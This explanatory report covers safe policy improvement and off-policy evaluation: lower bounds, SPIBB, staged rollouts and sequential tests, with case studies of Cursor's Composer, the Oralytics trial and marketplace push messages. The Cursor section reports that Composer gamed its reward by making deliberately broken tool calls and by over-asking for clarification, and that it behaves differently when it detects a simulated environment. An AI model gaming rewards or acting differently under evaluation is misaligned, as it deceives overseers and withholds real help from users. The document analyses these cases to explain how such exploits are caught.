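Dividing by the sum of the weights (4.5) instead of the number of records keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces some bias. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's predicted reward for the new policy and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues prefer this method in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) because it converges to the true value if either the model or the logged probabilities are right.

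These methods evaluate a fixed policy, whereas a bandit algorithm changes its policy as it learns. Alves and colleagues therefore use the estimates to pick promising candidates, and warn that the candidates may rank differently once they are learning online.

If the old policy chose actions at random, an operator can test how an algorithm learns by replaying that policy's records. The algorithm picks an action for each recorded visitor. If its choice matches the recorded action, it receives the recorded reward and learns from it; otherwise it skips the record. With five actions, only about a fifth of the records match.

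Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated data in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* to compare two rewards that favoured the same policy. The algorithm could observe one reward after every decision and the other after only 10% of decisions. The ordinary offline estimate was the same for both, but early in the replay the algorithm was 50 percentage points ahead when it used the reward it could observe every time.

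### Using a lower bound to accept or reject a policy

An estimate may be high by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore compute a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward. Let X be the weighted reward from one record, c a cap and V the variance of the capped values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward is at least

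average of min(X, c) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. It also keeps a few very large weights from inflating the allowance for luck. Thomas and colleagues use 5% of the records to choose the cap c and the rest to compute the bound.

In the Zonlex example, X never exceeds 3, so c can be 3. Suppose the true click rates are 0.5 for page A and 0.6 for page B. The old policy then earns 0.52 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.56. With δ = 0.05 and typical data, Zonlex needs about 1,250 records to show that the new policy earns at least 90% of what the old one does, and about 5,200 to show that it earns at least as much.

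Sequences of decisions need far more data because the weights for each step are multiplied together. In a simulated control problem with 20 steps, the largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, while the average was 0.19. From 100,000 records, a standard bound without a cap gave a useless lower limit of −5.8 million, whereas the capped bound gave 0.154.

Thomas and colleagues also simulated advertising, using a model fitted to data from a large company's website. Each record covered 20 choices of advertisement for one user. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one earned 0.086, or 12% more. It took 2 million records to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day might collect that many records in a week or two, but a hospital probably never could.

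Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn the bound into a release test:

1. Choose a floor, such as the old policy's estimated reward, and an error rate δ.
2. Use a fifth of the records to find one promising policy.
3. Compute that policy's lower bound from the other four-fifths.
4. Accept the policy if the bound is at least the floor. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

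The separate test data matter because a search through many policies will find some that look good by chance. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. Repeated releases have the same problem. For k tests with an error rate of δ each, the original paper limited the chance of any error to 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. An operator who plans 20 releases and wants a total error rate of 5% must therefore test each one at 0.25%.

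The paper also tries approximate bounds that need less data. One, the bootstrap, resamples the records many times to estimate how much their average varies. It found improvements with as few as 50 records, but its true error rate can exceed δ. In the simulations, the tests wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time. All versions assume the system still behaves as it did when the old policy was running.

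### Keeping to the old policy where data are thin

A release test can reject a policy, but it doesn't provide a way to find one that will pass. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) propose SPIBB, a method that keeps the new policy close to the old one where data is scarce. In each state, SPIBB copies the old policy's probability for any action with fewer than N records, then gives all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value.

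Suppose a hospital has 500 records of patients in one state, and N is 20.

| Drug | Records | Estimated value | Old policy | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 0.5 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 145 | 0.6 | 29% | 0% | 99% |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

An ordinary learning algorithm would give everyone drug C because of five good outcomes. SPIBB leaves C at 1% and moves patients from A to B, because B has enough data to support the change.

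Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid, using 100,000 random datasets. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but fairly often produced a disastrous one. Even large datasets contained some actions only once or twice, and the learner relied on those few records when they happened to show good results. A variant of SPIBB that is also allowed to reduce the probability of a rare action beat the old policy even when averaged over only its worst 1% of runs. This variant has no safety proof, but it usually did better than the version that has one.

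The theorem's bound is too loose to explain these results. For this grid, with N = 20 and δ = 0.05, it allows a loss of more than 100, while the old policy's value was 0.4. In practice, the operator has to choose N by experiment.

SPIBB also worked with a neural network in a simulated helicopter task, where it counted data from similar situations as partial evidence about each other. Ordinary deep learning produced a worse policy than the old one, while SPIBB produced a better one on average and, when N was high enough, in the worst 10% of runs too.

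The amount of data importance weighting needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas the proven bound on SPIBB's loss grows only linearly with the planning horizon, for a fixed limit on total reward. SPIBB needs the old policy's action probabilities, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) showed that SPIBB can estimate them from the same records with little loss of performance.

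### Offline checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to work with less data and fewer assumptions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in a problem to learn more from each record. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, which removes actions that might lead to states the operator has marked as unsafe. The shield improved average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce.

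*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) notes that guarantees of safe improvement still mostly cover offline learning with small tables of states. It extends the theory to online learning with neural networks by keeping each update close to the current policy. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or beat PPO, a standard method. These scores don't show that the guarantee's assumptions would hold for a company's customers.

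Other researchers work on the intervals around an estimate. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs intervals whose coverage holds with high probability for the operator's actual dataset, rather than on average over possible datasets. *PERRY* (2025) constructs intervals from both real and synthetic records.

A narrow interval for a policy's performance can miss the true value. Lee and colleagues used about 10,000 records from a fashion website to estimate the click rate of a policy whose true rate was 0.420%. A purely model-based method gave an interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true rate. Importance-weighted intervals contained it but were about 20 times as wide, too wide to detect any plausible improvement, so an operator with only these estimates has to test the policy on real users.

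### Releasing a policy to a small share of users

Suppose Zonlex runs an A/B test that gives the new policy to a random 10% of visitors. If the old policy earns μ₀ per visitor and the new one earns μ₁, the expected reward per visitor is

0.9 × μ₀ + 0.1 × μ₁

Clicks cannot be negative, so this is at least 0.9 × μ₀ even if the new policy gets no clicks. Zonlex therefore meets the cumulative baseline constraint in expectation at α = 0.1, without confidence bounds or a reward model. It doesn't require the value of μ₀ either, and an outdated record of the baseline doesn't affect this guarantee, because 90% of visitors still get the baseline.

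The limit fails if the new policy can cause losses, such as refunds or lawsuits, that exceed the reward it replaces, or if it affects the other 90% of users. For example, a delivery company that tests a new way of assigning drivers in one part of a city may leave fewer drivers for the rest. As with EpsMix, visitors assigned to the new policy have no separate protection.

Sending only a small share of visitors to a new page slows learning. By the formula used earlier for the pages that convert 10% and 12% of visitors, an even split needs about 3,800 visitors in total to separate them at 95% confidence. Sending 10% of visitors to the new page raises the total to about 11,100, because data on the new page arrives slowly. If the new page is the better one, Zonlex loses about 200 conversions during the test by showing the old page to everyone else, compared with 38 under the even split. If nine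 new pages shared the 10%, each would get about 1% of visitors, and comparing just one of them with the old page would take about 92,000 visitors.

Conservative UCB explores more as its lower bounds on reward rise. In a staged release, the operator has to raise the new policy's share of traffic, and can use the rule from EpsMix to calculate by how much.

### Checking the results more than once

A manager who checks a test every day and stops at the first significant result will often be misled. If two pages are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. With ten evenly spaced tests at that level as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The manager can instead plan for ten looks and test at the 0.5% level each time, or use a rule that remains valid however often anyone looks.

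Here is such a rule for withdrawing a new page when the old one is known to convert 10% of visitors:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each visitor to the new page, multiply the score by 0.5 if the visitor buys and by 1.056 if not.
3. Withdraw the page if the score ever reaches 20.

Each factor is the probability of an outcome if the page converts 5% of visitors, divided by its probability if the page converts 10%. This gives 0.05/0.10 for a sale and 0.95/0.90 for no sale. If the new page converts 10% or more, the score's expected value never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so Zonlex can check the score after every visitor and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly withdrawing a good page.

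If nobody buys, the rule withdraws the page after 56 visitors. It withdraws a page that converts 4% after about 125 visitors on average, with a loss of about 7.5 conversions. But a page that converts 8% will probably stay up, because its results look more like those of a 10% page than those of a 5% page. Zonlex can average several scores, each designed for a different rate, and still keep the 5% limit.

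Rollback means returning all users to the old policy. It is quick only if the old policy is still available and bad results show up soon. On the marketplace that Lee and colleagues studied, the outcome that mattered was a purchase or similar action within 30 days. More traffic makes smaller effects detectable, but it doesn't shorten the 30-day wait. Rollback also leaves the current state unchanged, so the shop that ordered too much stock would still have to sell it.

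### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the way people use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens (small pieces of text and code) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust the model's weights.
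4. Run the new version on a set of evaluations, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. Release it if there are no significant regressions.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The company first used this approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted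 about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't accept.

In A/B tests for Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how certain the smaller changes are.

Frequent releases make the pre-release check harder. One release every five hours is about 1,750 a year. By the kδ rule, each check would need an error rate of about 0.003% to keep that year's total chance of wrongly passing a worse version below 5%. Small losses can also add up. If each version were 0.1% worse than the last, no single check would be likely to detect the change, but the model would be about 3% worse after a week. Comparing new versions with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

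Evaluations may also differ from real use in ways the model can detect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently when it does. Cassano was discussing training, but the same ability would make a simulated pre-release test less reliable.

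### How the model exploited its reward

Cursor's model Composer uses tools, for example to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make incorrect calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting incorrect calls as failures.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the model can complete six of ten tasks. If it attempts all ten, its average reward is 0.2. If it instead makes a broken call on each of the four it can't complete, the system discards those four and the average rises to 1, even though users get no more help than before.

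In the other exploit, Composer could avoid a penalty by asking for clarification instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. With the same invented rewards, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2, while a question earns 0. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

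A guarantee on measured reward would not have prevented either exploit. If Cursor had required each version to earn, with high confidence, at least 90% of the previous version's measured reward, both exploits would have passed because they raise measured reward. More data would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A conservative bandit algorithm could have made things worse, because the false gains would have allowed it to explore more.

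Limiting how far each version could depart from the last would have slowed the change, but many small steps can still add up to a large one. The edit rate, which was not part of the reward, exposed the second exploit. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make exploits easier to notice than a simulator does, and that each exploit serves as a bug report. That is plausible when someone tracks the right quantity, but which quantity to track is not always obvious. If "edits stay in users' code" means the share of edits that survive, a model could raise that share by avoiding difficult edits.

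### Oralytics, a trial in digital health

Oralytics combines an electric toothbrush with a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe its trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. A version of Thompson sampling chose whether to send each participant a prompt about brushing, twice a day for 70 days, and updated its policy weekly using all participants' data. The reward combined brushing quality with an estimate of how a prompt affects later behaviour, since people may start to ignore frequent prompts.

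The designers had no proven baseline policy. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that their earlier study followed 32 people for 28 days without sending any messages, so its data could not be used to estimate the effect of a prompt. They ran a pilot with 10 participants in spring 2023, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). When the algorithm failed during the main trial, the system defaulted to sending a prompt with probability 0.5.

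The team also checked that the algorithm's probability of sending a prompt stayed within set limits. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the algorithm would still send a prompt 20% of the time when prompts seemed useless. These limits reduce reward somewhat, but they ensure that the algorithm keeps collecting data on both options. They also cap the importance weight of a single decision at 5, which helps analysts estimate how other policies would have performed.

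In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) sort problems by severity. Red problems could harm participants' experience or make the data scientifically useless, for example if someone receives far too many prompts. Yellow problems prevent the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green problems only need documenting. The Oralytics trial needed all three of its fallbacks.

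| Problem | Fallback | Use in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The phone can't get a new schedule | Follow the last one it received, which covers 70 days | Two outages of two days each, affecting 23 and 24 participants |
| The algorithm can't build a schedule properly | Send each prompt with probability 0.5 | Three days, affecting one, one and five participants |
| Data are missing or malformed | Store them but don't learn from them | Eight days, affecting one participant at a time |

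These fallbacks respond to technical faults, whereas Conservative UCB falls back when it cannot prove that an action is affordable.

The checks for too many prompts or invalid probabilities never found a problem, but other things went wrong. Oralytics staff noticed that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had sent out blank schedules before the algorithm's output was ready. In MiWaves, a similar trial with 122 young adults who used cannabis, the team removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list. The algorithm then gave some participants treatments meant for others. The team fixed the error within a day. Proofs about bandit algorithms assume that the system carries out the chosen action for the right person, so they don't cover faults like these.

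The algorithm did learn something about when prompts work. Trella and colleagues compared its estimates with those from 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in a given situation. The evidence suggested that prompts worked in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. Prompts did not help in the morning for people who already brushed well and used the app. In a third situation, a similar upward trend was probably due to chance.

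They also simulated a version that learned separately for each participant. Average brushing quality in that version was 69.4 seconds, compared with 69.7 for the shared policy, so pooling the data helped only slightly. Every participant in the real trial used Oralytics, so there was no control group. The team planned to start the second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

### Push messages on a marketplace

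Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack studied push notifications on a large consumer marketplace, where a bandit algorithm chose among about five messages. Purchases and similar conversions took weeks to arrive, so the algorithm learned from a same-day signal. Users with a stronger signal were more likely to convert, but the messages that produced the most signal tended to produce the fewest conversions. The rank correlation across messages was about −0.8, although five messages are too few for a firm conclusion.

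An invented example shows how both can be true. Zonlex sends each of two messages to 100 people.

| Message | People who tap | Buyers among them | Buyers among the rest | Total buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 20 | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Across both messages, 31% of people who tap go on to buy, compared with 2% of the rest. An algorithm that maximises taps will still choose message X, which sells less, even if nobody exploits the reward. As with Cursor's reward, a guarantee about taps would not protect sales.

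The team then chose a different reward and ran a new test with LinUCB and five messages. At least 10% of decisions were uniformly random. One message in five is the algorithm's preferred one, so this random share diverts about 8% of notifications from it. If all of those notifications earned nothing, the random share would cost 8% of conversions. The actual cost was probably much smaller, because the messages performed about equally well among the users who produced most conversions. (Lee and colleagues do not publish it, and LinUCB also explores in the other 90% of decisions.)

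The random share let the team check its choice of reward. After 25 days, the messages that a one-day reward would have promoted ranked in the middle or at the bottom. The test showed no overall business gain, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the messages. In one group of users, whose messages did differ, the learned policy did 43% better than random assignment, but this finding was exploratory.

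### Which protections are proved?

| System | What follows mathematically from the design | What depends on people and software |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | No published limit on how bad a new version can be | Evaluations before release, A/B tests, monitoring of the edit rate |
| Oralytics | Limited probabilities keep both options in use and cap the importance weights | The pilot, alerts, fallbacks and manual checks |
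| Push messages | Each of the five messages gets at least 2% of notifications | The choice of reward and later checks against conversions |

The mathematical protections in the table mostly preserve the quality of the data, and none of them guarantees a minimum quality for what users receive. Cursor's training method is based on a theorem that gives a way to estimate the direction in which to change the model to raise its average reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular update will improve the model, so Cursor tests each version.

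None of these three systems uses a conservative bandit algorithm, and neither does Target's recommender, which uses ordinary LinUCB. Wu, Kazerouni, Garcelon, Deb and their colleagues tested such algorithms in simulations or on existing datasets. Some company may run one without having published it. But if an operator can tolerate a 10% loss, trying the new policy on a random 10% of traffic gives a similar floor on performance with fewer assumptions, and most companies that run A/B tests have the software to do this.
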